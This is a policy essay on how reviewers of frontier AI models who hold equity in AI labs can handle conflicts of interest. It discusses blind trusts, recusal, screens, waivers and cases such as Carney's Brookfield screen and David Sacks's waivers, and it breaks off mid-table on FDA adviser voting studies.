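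The trustee can't be a relative, employee or business partner of the official. The Act would allow an independent lawyer or accountant, but the Office of Government Ethics accepts only banks and investment advisers except in unusual cases (*Executive Branch Qualified Trusts*, 2012). No single person may own more than 10% of the bank or advisory firm.

The official and the trustee may communicate about the trust only in writing and on a few subjects, and the ethics office must approve each message in advance. The official can ask for cash, or say that she prefers growth to income, but she can't ask for a particular mix of stocks and bonds. She can also order the trustee to sell an original asset that conflicts with her new duties. She receives the trust's total value every quarter and enough information about its income to file her taxes. An official who wilfully seeks forbidden information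 risks a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which is a weak deterrent for someone with $1 million in the trust.

A reviewer who puts assets in a blind trust will still remember what they were. So for section 208 and the other conflict rules, the Ethics in Government Act treats each original asset as hers until the trustee tells her that it has been sold or that what remains is worth less than $1,000. Assets that the trustee buys later don't count, because she doesn't know what they are. The Congressional Research Service's *The Use of Blind Trusts By Federal Officials* points out that the trust only becomes blind as the trustee sells the old assets and buys new ones.

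### What happens to private shares in a trust

The example reviewer would need her old lab's consent to put her 10,000 shares into a trust, because that is also a transfer. Her options and RSUs would almost certainly have to stay outside the trust.

The Act also requires each asset to be free of restrictions on its transfer or sale, unless the ethics office expressly approves them. The model trust document from the Office of Government Ethics (2025) includes a schedule for listing such restrictions, so the office evidently expects to approve some. But its approval only allows the shares into the trust. Like the reviewer, the trustee could sell them only with the lab's consent and in an approved sale.

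A reviewer who puts 10,000 shares of a private AI lab into a blind trust knows that the trustee can't sell them until the lab arranges a sale. Until then, she can be as sure of what she owns as if the shares were in her own account. If the trust holds nothing else, she can also use its quarterly total to work out how much the trustee thinks each share is worth. If the total falls from $1 million to $900,000, the trustee now values the shares at $90 each.

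A harsh finding that cut the price by 10% would still cost her $170,000, and section 208 would still bar her from the review. The regulation's overview says a blind trust provides "true 'blindness'", but a later section says the assets an official put in could still influence her, which is more accurate for private shares.

### Diversified trusts

A qualified diversified trust avoids the wait. The conflict laws stop applying to assets as soon as they enter it, because no single decision is likely to do much for a portfolio spread across many companies and industries. But the conditions are strict:

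- Every security must be readily marketable, which the model document from the Office of Government Ethics (2025) defines partly by whether newspapers regularly print its daily price.
- No company can make up more than 5% of the portfolio, and no economic or geographic sector more than 20%.
- The initial portfolio can't include companies with substantial activities in the official's main area of responsibility.

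A private lab's shares have no daily price. Even if they had one, the reviewer's $1 million of shares would have to sit in a portfolio worth at least $20 million. The last condition would exclude the shares anyway, since AI is her area of responsibility, and would exclude Anthropic's listed shares for the same reason. She could sell her shares and put the proceeds into a diversified trust, but the sale alone would remove the conflict.

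The ethics office also allows a hybrid trust with a blind part and a diversified part. This could help a reviewer who has a large portfolio besides her lab stock, but the lab stock would have to go into the blind part.

### Jimmy Carter's peanuts and Paul Martin's ships

When Jimmy Carter became US president in January 1977, he owned farmland and most of a peanut warehouse business in Plains, Georgia. He put them into a trust run by Charles Kirbo, an Atlanta lawyer and close friend. Kirbo would probably not have counted as independent under the Act that Carter signed the following year. Carter still knew that he was in the peanut business, and his administration ran the federal price supports for peanuts.

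Jimmy Carter's blind trust hid from him how his peanut business was doing. After losing the 1980 election, he learned that it was about $1 million in debt, and he sold it. A trust would hide less from a reviewer with shares in a leading AI lab, because newspapers report what investors will pay for the lab.

Paul Martin owned Canada Steamship Lines, a large private shipping company, when he became Canada's finance minister in 1993. He kept it under a blind management agreement, which let him go on owning the company while other people ran it. He still knew what he owned, and he could receive briefings about events that might seriously affect its value.

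Martin handed the company to his three sons in 2003, a few months before he became prime minister. That ended his ownership, but most people still care how their children's company does. In early 2004 the government disclosed that the company and its affiliates had received about C$161 million in federal business since 1993. It had earlier put the figure at about C$137,000. A government that can be that wrong about its dealings with a minister's company will struggle to identify which decisions he should have avoided.

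### Mark Carney's Brookfield interests

Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired Brookfield Asset Management until January 2025. The company is part of an investment group that owns about 2,000 companies. At the end of 2024 he held 409,300 Brookfield stock options worth about US$6.8 million, according to Parliament Audit's *The Prime Minister Still Holds $6.8 Million in Brookfield Stock Options* (2026). He is also entitled to a share of the profits of a Brookfield fund he helped set up. Justin Beber, Brookfield's chief operating officer, told members of parliament that the fund should mature between 2032 and 2034 (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025). Beber agreed that such holdings gain value when Brookfield does well, whether or not they are in a blind trust.

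Carney put his assets in a blind trust. Canadian law counts this as divestment, but under section 208 an American official who did the same would still be treated as owning the assets. According to the committee's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2026), Canada's ethics commissioner, Konrad von Finckenstein, acknowledged that Carney knows which assets he put in the trust and could profit from decisions that raise their value. He added that the trustee may have sold some of them since.

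The trustee may have good reasons not to sell, though. In Ricochet's *Carney's finances ignite showdown over conflict of interest laws*, the ethics scholar Ian Stedman argues that a trustee has a duty to act in the owner's interest, and so won't exercise options until doing so is profitable. If he is right, a conscientious trustee could prolong the conflict for years.

In July 2025, Carney and the commissioner added a screen, under which officials keep certain matters away from him until someone else has decided them. *Annex A*, from the Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, lists the entities covered in 103 entries. Carney had a management or oversight role in the first 25. The next four appear in Canada's registry of lobbyists, and the commissioner's office identified the other 74 from public records. More than a dozen names appear twice, so the number of entities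 is closer to 90.

Michael Sabia, the country's most senior civil servant, and Marc-André Blanchard, Carney's chief of staff, run the screen. By November 2025 they had considered 13 matters and applied the screen to six, including two changes to the tax system. They had consulted the commissioner each time.

Critics have three main complaints:

- The screen generally lets Carney take part in decisions of "general application", which affect Brookfield along with many other companies. Duff Conacher, co-founder of the campaign group Democracy Watch, puts these at 99% of decisions. That figure is presumably rhetorical, but a prime minister does spend much of his time on them.
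- Both administrators work for the man they are screening.
- The list is short. Democracy Watch says that it leaves out more than 2,500 companies, as Peltz (2026), in *Carney knowingly profiting off investments, experts say*, reported in November 2026. The commissioner had accepted Brookfield's assurance that Carney's interest in the others was minimal.

In April 2026 the committee recommended that prime ministers sell all such assets within 60 days of taking office, because "placement in a blind trust does not constitute true divestment". Its Liberal members dissented, calling this a rule built around one person. They also cited the ethics commissioners of Ontario and Quebec, who had seen no evidence that trusts don't work. Eight Ontario ministers had trusts, and none also had a screen.

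The dissenters have a point about tailoring a law to one politician. But the lack of evidence against trusts isn't very reassuring, since nobody can observe whether a minister thought about her shares when making a decision. Ontario's trusts may also hold ordinary listed investments, which a trustee can replace within weeks.

Carney's options should be easier to sell than a private lab's shares, because Brookfield is listed and a trustee could probably exercise them and sell the stock in a few days. His commissioner still thought the trust needed a screen as well. A screen also suits a prime minister better than a technical reviewer, because he has plenty of work that doesn't involve Brookfield, while a reviewer whose panel assesses only her old lab would be screened from all of its work.

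### What a trust can still do

A trust does take some decisions away from the reviewer. The trustee votes her shares, which could matter if the lab asks shareholders to approve a merger or restructuring during the review. The trustee also decides whether to sell in a tender offer.

Control over when to sell is probably the more important of the two. Suppose the reviewer learns in confidence that the new model has passed its hardest safety tests. If she controlled her shares, she might skip the next tender offer and wait for a higher price. If the model had failed, she might rush to sell, perhaps illegally.

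A standing sale instruction deals with this problem. Before the reviewer sees anything confidential, she signs an order for the trustee to sell every share it can at the first window the lab approves. The order shouldn't set a minimum price, because a minimum could keep the shares in the trust through several tender offers. It should forbid the trustee to buy shares in the lab or its competitors afterwards, and require the trustee to tell the panel when it has sold the last share. If a lawyer drafts the order carefully, it can also serve as a 10b5-1 plan once the lab is listed.

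This kind of trust isn't meant to be blind. The reviewer can work out roughly what it holds from the dates of the lab's share sales. Its advantage over a simple promise to sell is that she can't change her mind. The political ethicist Andrew Stark made a similar suggestion to the Canadian committee. The trustee would have to sell the assets and reinvest the proceeds, and the official would stay out of related decisions until the trustee had done so.

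A review board outside government can write these terms into its own trust document. They fit less easily into a US qualified trust. An official who already has a trust can order the sale of an original asset when new duties create a conflict. Someone who sets up a trust to join the panel can't easily use that provision, because the duties aren't new. She would need the ethics office to approve a change to its model document. Promising the sale in her ethics agreement might be simpler, especially as the Senate Ethics Committee's *Qualified Blind Trusts Guide* warns that a trust isn't always the best option.

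### The example reviewer's shares before and after a listing

Suppose the example reviewer puts her 10,000 shares into a trust with a standing sale instruction, and her old lab's next tender offer is eight months away. If the panel gives its advice in the third month, the trust will have done little to reduce her conflict of interest, because the trustee will have sold nothing and her stake will still be worth $1.62 million.

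In the eighth month the trustee sells all 10,000 shares at $85 and tells her. The trust receives $850,000 and can invest whatever is left after she takes up to $190,400 for federal tax. But she still owns options and RSUs worth $515,000 at the tender price, so Section 208 still bars her from the lab's review, and the trustee cannot change that.

A listing would help more. Suppose the lab lists at $100 a share on the day she sets up the trust, with a lock-up like Anthropic's. Her RSUs become shares, she pays $80,000 to exercise her options, and she moves all the shares into the trust. If the lab withholds no shares for tax, the trustee could sell 1,700 of her 17,000 shares on the first day and the last of them about a year later. She could have sold them on the same timetable without the trust.

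Under the federal rules, the trust could keep her disqualified slightly longer than selling the shares herself would. If she sold them herself, she could use the exemption for small holdings once her household was down to 150 shares. A trustee wouldn't tell her when the holding reached that point, only when fewer than ten shares were left, because at $100 each they would be worth less than $1,000.

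## Recusal and limited roles for a reviewer who keeps the stake

If the example reviewer still has her 17,000 shares, options and stock units when the panel starts work, she can keep them and stay out of anything that affects their value. She gives up almost nothing by recusing herself and doesn't need her old lab's consent. But the panel loses her help on the lab she knows best, so recusal only makes sense if the panel reviews several labs.

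### Writing the recusal down

*Recusal Obligation and Screening Arrangements* (Potts, 1999) gave US federal ethics officials a model recusal memo for employees to fill in. The employee names the asset, describes the matters she will stay out of and says who will handle them instead. She sends copies to her supervisor and to the people who pass work to her. The Office of Government Ethics, which Potts directed, updated the guidance in 2014.

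The example reviewer's recusal memo should name the company. Potts warned that a general promise to avoid anything that affects one's finances may not alert the employee when a conflict comes up. Emil Michael's ethics agreement had this weakness, so a colleague who read it would not have known to keep xAI's paperwork away from him. The reviewer's memo would list her shares, options and RSUs in her old lab, along with the matters she will avoid, such as reviews of the lab's models, investigations of its safety incidents and disputes over the panel's access to its systems.

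The panel should do its own check of the list of companies. When a Canadian MP asked why about 95% of Brookfield's companies were missing from Mark Carney's screen, the ethics commissioner began by saying that the list had "the names we were furnished", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The list, published by the Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, usefully gives a reason for each group of companies, so a reader can tell the ones Carney helped to run from those included out of caution.

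The panel then needs a gatekeeper, who sees incoming work first and sends anything on the list to someone else. Potts noted that this person needn't be an ethics official, so the panel's secretary could do it. The gatekeeper shouldn't report to the reviewer. If the reviewer chairs the panel, the vice-chair should take over any matter on the list and supervise the staff who work on it.

In doubtful cases, the gatekeeper should keep the work away from the reviewer first and decide afterwards, because a reviewer can't forget a confidential test result once she has seen it. According to a briefing for the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, Carney's officials apply the screen as soon as a file might trigger it, and mark the documents as not to be shown to him.

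A gatekeeper can screen the reviewer's documents but not her conversations, so her colleagues also need to know which lab she is avoiding. The campaign group Democracy Watch complains in *More Key Information to Close Unethical Loopholes* (2026) that Carney partly enforces his own screen. Some self-enforcement is unavoidable, since only the reviewer can end a phone call when a former colleague starts talking about the new model. But she shouldn't decide whether a doubtful matter is on the list.

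A review panel should log each recusal, with the date, the matter and the person who took over. Potts suggested also recording contacts that get through by accident. Canadian ministers must publicly declare a recusal within 60 days, but the law doesn't require anyone to disclose how a screen is applied, so the public may never learn about a matter that a screen kept from a minister. A panel can avoid this gap by naming the recused members in each report. It should also have someone other than the gatekeeper check the log once or twice a year.

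Finally, the list needs regular review. The reviewer might sell some shares, her husband might join another lab, or her old lab might buy a competitor. Carney's screen covers the companies he knew about on the day his blind trust was set up, so it doesn't cover companies Brookfield buys later. A panel could review its lists every three months and whenever a large merger is announced. Potts advised that recusal may no longer be a workable remedy if the reviewer has to sit out much of the panel's important work.

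### Which companies and rules to cover

The reviewer should obviously stay out of reviews of her old lab, but it is less clear whether she should also avoid reviewing its rivals.

One argument for narrow recusal is that the reviewer has a weaker incentive to distort reviews of rivals. A harsh review of a rival helps her only if its customers move to her old lab rather than a third one, and even then she would gain $34,000, a fifth of the $170,000 she could lose on a review of her old lab. Narrow recusal is also easier to apply, since the gatekeeper only has to look for one company's name. It also keeps more experts available to review, which matters a great deal when there are so few.

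US institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that approve research on people, also exclude members with conflicts of interest. Some members of a national board for childhood cancer trials were investigators in the Children's Oncology Group, the network that runs most of these trials. OHRP, the federal office that oversees the boards, decided it could accept, with some changes, the National Cancer Institute's criteria for when such members had a conflict. Presumably these members could still review some of the network's trials.

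The case for wide recusal is strongest when a few companies dominate the market. The assessment tool that the Canadian officials shared with the committee includes an example from mortgage insurance. Carney may take part in decisions that affect a broad class of companies, unless a company on his list would benefit disproportionately. But Canada has only two main mortgage insurers, and one of them, Sagen, is on the list. The officials concluded that two companies aren't a broad class, so they keep mortgage insurance matters away from him.

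A review of one AI lab can affect the others even if no customers switch suppliers. If a panel accepts a weak argument that lab B's model is safe, lab A will probably offer the same argument a few months later and expect the same answer. A reviewer with stock in lab A might therefore be too lenient with lab B, but she also has a reason to be too harsh, because the two labs compete. A panel that knows about her stake can't tell which effect is larger, so it can't easily correct for her bias.

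Stakes in a lab's investors and suppliers usually need less attention. Suppose a reviewer holds $100,000 of Alphabet stock and the panel reviews Anthropic, of which Google owns about 14%. If Anthropic fell 10% from its offer-price value of about $1.5 trillion, Google would lose $21 billion. If Alphabet were worth $4 trillion, that would be about 0.5% of its value, or roughly $500 for the reviewer. Google's competing models might also gain from Anthropic's trouble. Excluding her over the investment alone would be excessive, but the competition might still be a reason to exclude her.

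The reverse case can matter more. A lab may depend on one investor for most of its funding, or on one supplier for its computing power, while the investor or supplier barely depends on the lab. If the panel had to decide whether that supplier could keep serving AI companies, a reviewer with stock in the lab should not take part in the decision.

Rules that bind the whole industry are harder to handle, because every reviewer with a stake in any lab has some interest in them. Under the Canadian tool, a decision is of general application if it affects an undetermined group, but not if it concerns a regulated activity and an identifiable group. By that test, a privacy law for all businesses would be of general application, but a testing standard for five frontier labs would not.

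A sensible default might be for a reviewer with a large stake to sit out anything about her own lab, decisions that could delay or block a direct rival's model, and rules that apply only to frontier developers. She could still review a rival's model when the review has no effect on its release, or assess a small company that sells something different. A federal panel may have less choice, because section 208 can require wider recusal.

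### A nine-member panel with a quorum of five

Suppose a panel has nine members and needs five for a quorum. Four members, including the example reviewer, hold stakes in lab A. Two hold stakes in lab B, and one of those two also holds a stake in lab A. The other four have no stake in either lab.

| Rule | Members who can review lab A | Members who can review lab B |
|---|---|---|
| No recusal | 9 | 9 |
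| Recusal from one's own lab only | 5, of whom 1 has a stake in B | 7, of whom 3 have a stake in A |
| Recusal from every lab | 4 | 4 |

Narrow recusal lets the panel keep working, but all five eligible members must attend a review of lab A. If each has a 10% chance of being absent, independently of the others, the panel will fall short of its quorum about 41% of the time. For lab B, it can spare two members and will fall short only about 3% of the time.

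Narrow recusal is also unfair to lab B. Three of its seven reviewers own part of lab A, and they need only one more vote for a majority. Only one of lab A's five reviewers owns part of lab B. If the two labs compete closely, lab B could reasonably object to a harsh finding that passed by four votes to three.

Wide recusal solves this problem but leaves only four reviewers, one fewer than the quorum. Under guidance for IRBs from the US health department (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration, members recused because of a conflict don't count towards the quorum, and the minutes can't record them as abstaining. An AI panel should copy this rule and not count recused members who sit silently in the room, since otherwise a review could be valid with only one or two people doing it.

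The panel could lower its quorum to three, but then two people could decide whether a frontier model is safe. Appointing alternates would be better. The HHS guidance lets an alternate replace a conflicted member for a single study, and recommends that the minutes name the member and give the reason. With three alternates who have no stakes, the panel would have seven eligible reviewers for either lab, and would again fall short of a quorum only about 3% of the time. But it would have to find seven qualified people without stakes, and it may have appointed people with stakes because it couldn't find enough without them.

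Before appointing anyone, a panel can count how many members would remain for each review it plans. If it expects ten reviews in a year and three are of lab A, narrow recusal keeps the example reviewer out of three. If the other seven are of lab A's direct rivals, wide recusal keeps her out of all ten, and the panel would have little reason to appoint her.

### The ethics-board rule on conflicted members

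An IRB can still learn from a member who has a conflict. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (45 CFR 46.107(d), 2020), a member with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review of a project "except to provide information requested by the IRB". The exception is useful because the member may be one of the scientists running the study and know details that nobody else on the board does. But she can only answer the board's questions, so she can't volunteer a defence of the study.

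Under UC Davis' *Conflicting Interests of IRB Members*, a board member with a conflict tells the chair, stays in the room only to answer questions about the research, and leaves before the discussion and the vote. If she was the study's assigned reviewer, the board's staff reassign the review.

The same federal regulation lets a board invite outside experts, who can't vote. AAHRPP's *Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* (2025), which is used to accredit research ethics programmes, applies the restriction on conflicted members to consultants too, partly because a conflict can damage a review's credibility even if it doesn't change the result. An AI panel that followed this rule couldn't remove a conflicted reviewer from its membership and then bring her back as an expert adviser without restrictions.

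### Answering questions without judging the model

An AI panel can adapt the rule by letting the conflicted reviewer answer factual questions while other people choose the tests, draft the findings and vote. She could explain what an entry in the lab's test logs means, or say whether a safety filter normally runs during a particular test. Someone else can check her answers against the lab's documents.

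She shouldn't say whether a 4% failure rate is acceptable, because that is for the panel to judge. A question such as whether the failures came from a faulty test is harder to classify. It sounds factual, and she may well be the best person to answer it, but if she persuades the panel that the failures aren't real, the release goes ahead and her shares keep their value. The panel could ask her how to find out whether the test was faulty, and then have someone without a stake check it.

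Written questions and answers are safest. The panel can send her three or four questions, circulate her replies to everyone and attach them to its report. This takes longer than a conversation, perhaps a few days per round, but it leaves a record of what she told the panel.

The lab's own staff, who have bigger conflicts, already explain its tests and defend its results to the panel. If the panel treats the example reviewer's answers as it treats theirs, knowing that they aren't neutral, her information should do little harm, and she may be more candid than a current employee whose manager is listening. The danger is that the panel will trust her more than the lab's staff because she is a colleague.

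This arrangement fits private review boards better than federal panels. Section 208 covers advice as well as votes, so a federal adviser who answered an important question could break the law unless she had written permission to take part.

### How a limited role can fail

The most obvious risk is informal influence. A reviewer who leaves the room for the vote may still have lunch with the people who voted. They know what a harsh finding would cost her, and may not want to impose that on someone they like. Under the Canadian officials' tool, Carney must leave a meeting, in person or online, because his mere presence might seem to influence other ministers. But leaving the room does nothing about friendships, which will be common on a panel of experts who used to work together. A secret ballot might help a little.

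She may also have shaped the review before she withdrew from it. Suppose she joined the panel a year ago and designed its standard tests, which don't cover the kind of failure that her old lab's models are prone to. The gap may be unintentional, because people tend to test for problems they already know about. But if the panel uses those tests on the lab's new model, her choices limit what it can find, even though she has sat out every meeting. A reviewer without a stake should check the tests before the panel uses them and add any that seem to be missing.

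Finally, she may control what the panel hears. If she is the only person who understands the lab's systems, the panel may not know what to ask. She can answer every question truthfully without mentioning that the lab runs a second, less protected version of the model for its largest customers.

The panel could end by asking the reviewer whether there is anything else it should know. This makes it harder for her to stay silent about a serious fault, but it also lets her argue the lab's case. It is probably worth asking if her answer goes on the record. The panel can also ask the lab and another former employee who has sold their shares the same questions, and compare the answers. If it can't find anyone else who understands the answers, it is relying on her judgement whatever it calls her role, and recusal hasn't removed the conflict.

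### Seats for people with no stake

A panel can instead reserve some seats for people with no stake in any lab. Each IRB must similarly have at least one member with no affiliation to the institution, personally or through close family. A single unaffiliated member can ask awkward questions but can still be outvoted.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust goes much further, because its trustees are all supposed to be financially disinterested. According to Anthropic, the special stock that lets them choose most of the directors carries no economic rights, so they don't gain from it when the company's value rises. Their power has limits, though. A company organised by Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have large stakes, has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

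The trust is an imperfect model for a technical panel. Its trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and their main power is to choose directors. Choosing directors takes judgement about people more than an ability to read test logs. A review panel needs several members who can read the logs, and many people with that skill hold equity.

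Reserving most of the votes for people with no stake is more realistic than excluding everyone who has one. If six of the nine seats went to people with no stake, the panel could recuse the other three members from every review of a frontier lab's models and still have a quorum with one person absent. Those three would never vote on a frontier model, so the panel might do better to make them advisers from the start and give their seats to people who can vote. The panel would keep their knowledge and wouldn't have to work out before each meeting who was allowed to stay.

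A reviewer who has no stake when appointed can acquire one later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee of Anthropic's trust in January 2026 and had left by August because he had joined the company, as Social Science Space (2026) noted. He was right to step down, and nothing suggests that he did anything improper as a trustee. But a reviewer who hopes to work for a lab has a reason to please it before she owns any shares. A panel could ask people in reserved seats to wait a year after leaving before taking a job or equity from any lab they have reviewed, though some good candidates would refuse.

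## Waivers that let a reviewer with a stake take part

If a panel badly needs the example reviewer and she can't sell her equity in time, a written waiver can let her take part anyway. A private review board can set its own rules for granting waivers. A federal agency must apply one of two tests in section 208 and issue the waiver before she starts work on the matter.

### The two federal tests

Any executive branch employee is eligible for a waiver under the first test, section 208(b)(1). The official who appoints her must find that her financial interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of her services, in the words of LegalFix's *§ 2640.301*. The main question is whether the interest is likely to tempt her. An agency can mention its need for her, but that alone can't justify the waiver.

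The second test, in section 208(b)(3), applies only to special government employees on committees set up under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs most federal panels of outside advisers. The official granting the waiver must certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest, according to LegalFix's *§ 2640.302*. An adviser with a large interest can therefore receive a waiver if they are hard enough to replace.

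Under both tests, the official considers the type of interest, who holds it, its value and its size relative to the person's other assets. The 2006 review *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that the FDA used similar factors when it regularly waived its advisers' conflicts. For the second test, the official also considers how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone similar without the conflict.

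*5 C.F.R. § 2640.303 Consultation and notification regarding waivers*, as published by Chan Robles, requires the agency to consult the Office of Government Ethics "when practicable" before granting a waiver, and to send the office a copy of the waiver. The office can object to the waiver but can't veto it.

### What to put in a waiver

A sound waiver lets a stranger check the reasoning. It should state:

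- **The holding.** This means the number of shares, options and RSUs, their value, and the price and date behind that value.
- **Its share of her net worth.** The dollar amount should appear next to the percentage, because either figure can mislead without the other.
- **The matters it covers.** The Justice Department has a template for waiving a conflict in one specific case, which is a good default. A waiver for "AI policy" covers almost anything.
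- **The alternatives the agency tried.** These include selling the stake, recusal, a limited role and other candidates, with a reason why each one failed.
- **An expiry date.** The waiver could end when the panel reports or when the lab next lets her sell, whichever comes first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick got a waiver that let him keep large financial and property interests only temporarily, as NOTUS's *The White House Has Given Howard Lutnick a ‘Limited’ Waiver* reported.
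- **Where and when the agency will publish it.** Federal agencies only have to release a waiver to people who ask for it (CustomsMobile's *§ 2640.304*), and nobody can ask for a document they haven't heard of.

Under the text in OpenJurist's *18 USC 208*, a published waiver of the second kind also can't describe an interest in more detail than the adviser's own disclosure form required. Many part-time advisers file Form 450, so the public may learn that one of them has lab stock but not how much. An agency could ask the adviser to let it publish the amount.

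### The example reviewer under each test

Suppose the example reviewer has a net worth of $2 million. Her $1.62 million stake is 81% of it. An official who wanted her on the panel that assesses her old lab's next model might draft this under the first test:

> The reviewer holds 10,000 shares, 4,000 options and 3,000 RSUs in the lab. At $100 a share, they are worth $1.62 million, which is 81% of her net worth. A 10% fall in the share price would cost her $170,000. She is one of seven members, and the agency makes the final decision. Her interest is therefore not so substantial as to be likely to affect her services.

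The last sentence doesn't follow from the others. She owns $380,000 apart from the stake, and a 10% fall would cost her the equivalent of 45% of that. Being one of seven makes her vote less likely to decide the outcome, but it doesn't change what she would lose. Selling her shares in a tender offer at $85 wouldn't be enough either, because after federal tax her remaining options and RSUs would still be about a third of her net worth.

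The official can more easily justify a waiver if the review is unlikely to move the share price. If there is a one-in-fifty chance that the price falls 10%, the reviewer's average loss is $3,400, or 0.17% of her net worth. That might be small enough to allow a waiver for a background report on testing methods. But if the panel decides whether the lab can release its main model, her average loss could be $85,000, and it's hard to see how an honest official could sign the waiver.

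Under the second test, the draft might read:

> The panel needs someone who has run this lab's tests for dangerous capabilities. The agency approached 12 other people with that experience. Seven hold equity in the lab or a direct rival, three declined, and two could not start for three months. The need for the reviewer's services therefore outweighs the potential for a conflict.

This draft is much stronger, but it has two weak points. A three-month wait may be acceptable, so the official should explain why he thinks it isn't. More importantly, the draft shows that the panel needs her knowledge, but she can supply that without choosing the tests or voting. The agency could waive the conflict only for written answers to the panel's factual questions. That would make this limited role lawful on a federal panel, where section 208 otherwise bars even advice. If the official also wants her to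 vote, he has to explain why the panel needs her judgement in particular, even though 81% of her wealth depends on the company she is judging.

### David Sacks's waivers

The best-known waivers for AI holdings went to a policy adviser, not a technical reviewer. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He was a special government employee and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. In March 2025 the White House gave him two waivers under the first test, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI.

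Sacks and Craft first sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks, according to Weiss (2025). Before he took the job, these holdings had included Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana. A White House memo that appeared online in June, more than two months after the waiver, showed that he was also selling stakes in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta, Axios (2025) reported.

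Sacks kept many holdings that were hard to sell. Senator Elizabeth Warren went through the crypto memo page by page in a letter to the ethics office, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Through Craft, Sacks still owned illiquid stakes in private crypto companies, worth less than 3.8% of his investment assets. He was still disposing of three other holdings, and the White House expected the price of his interests in some Sequoia funds to become fixed. Fixing the price is useful for private assets because the seller stops gaining or losing with the fund, even if the sale takes months to complete.

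White House counsel David Warrington wrote that Sacks's job would "likely require" substantial involvement in matters affecting these investments, according to CREW's *If White House employees are working for free, what are they getting*. He waived the conflict for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That covers rules for the whole industry but not, for example, a contract with one company. His main reason was that the remaining investments were a small fraction of what Sacks and Craft owned. Goldstein, in *Trump’s Crypto-Invested AI Czar Cleared to Oversee Crypto*, put crypto at 3.7% of Craft's total assets, including 2.4% in the crypto company BitGo.

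Percentages like these make it easier for rich people to get waivers. If Sacks had $1 billion invested, 3.8% would be $38 million, more than 20 times the example reviewer's whole stake. It is reasonable to consider percentages, because losing $38 million would change a billionaire's life less than losing $1.62 million would change the reviewer's. But people don't stop caring about $38 million because they have a lot more, and the public is unlikely to regard it as trivial. Warren asked for the total value of Sacks's investments and pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the percentages without his disclosure form.

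The dispute over the AI waiver was mostly about which companies counted as AI companies. The waiver labelled 11 of his remaining investments as AI interests. In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his filings, held directly or through Craft, and found that 449 had ties to AI. The filings classed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although they promoted AI products or services on their websites. Forty-one had AI in their names. The White House had written that many of the software companies didn't use AI "in their core business in any material way", but that many probably would in the future.

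Neither number is a good measure of the conflict. By late 2025 most software companies advertised some AI feature, so the newspaper's count presumably includes firms that AI policy barely affects. But the White House predicted that many of these companies would come to use AI, which was a reason to treat them as affected by AI policy, and Sacks was helping to write the government's long-term plan for the industry. His filings don't give the value of the stakes he kept or the dates of his sales, so a reader can't tell how much money was involved or whether he profited from his own policies before he sold.

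Craft's stake in BitGo shows how a small percentage can matter. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a constant price. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, which serves companies that issue stablecoins. That stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. BitGo advertised that its service fitted the new law and filed to go public two months after the law passed. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. That may be true, but section 208 also covers benefits that a company shares with its industry.

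Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Hoffman told The New York Times that the office had decided which types of AI company Sacks should sell.

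Sacks's point about the cost is fair, and critics who mention only what he kept leave out how much he gave up. But that sacrifice doesn't show that his remaining investments were too small to influence him. Any approval from the office would carry more weight if the process had been more independent. Warrington wrote in his memo that the final decision belonged to the White House, and Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director the month before. Clark's criticism of the analysis seems right, at least for AI. An official can't judge whether hundreds of holdings are insubstantial without adding up their value, and if the White House did so, it didn't publish the total.

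Sacks left the post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Twelve of its 13 members are technology executives or investors, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of such appointments. The council is an advisory committee, so its members can receive waivers under the easier second test.

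### How FDA advisers with conflicts voted

Nobody has studied whether equity changes how people review AI models. The closest evidence comes from the FDA's advisory committees, where outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA acted in line with these votes in most cases between 2010 and 2021.

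In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) used agendas and transcripts to examine conflicts and votes at 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Overall, 28% of members and voting consultants had a conflict, but only 1% of members were recused.

The researchers then compared how people with and without conflicts voted on particular drugs. Conflicts were weakly associated with favourable votes. In a recount without the conflicted members, most results were less favourable to the drug, but the majority didn't change at any meeting. The finding that no outcome would have changed is more convincing because Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted stricter rules.

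Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed much more data in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 people at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used logistic regression to compare members with different financial ties, and separated those tied only to the drug's sponsor from those also tied to its competitors.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with a member with no ties | If a member with no ties has a 50% chance |
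|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times (p = 0.03) | 60% |
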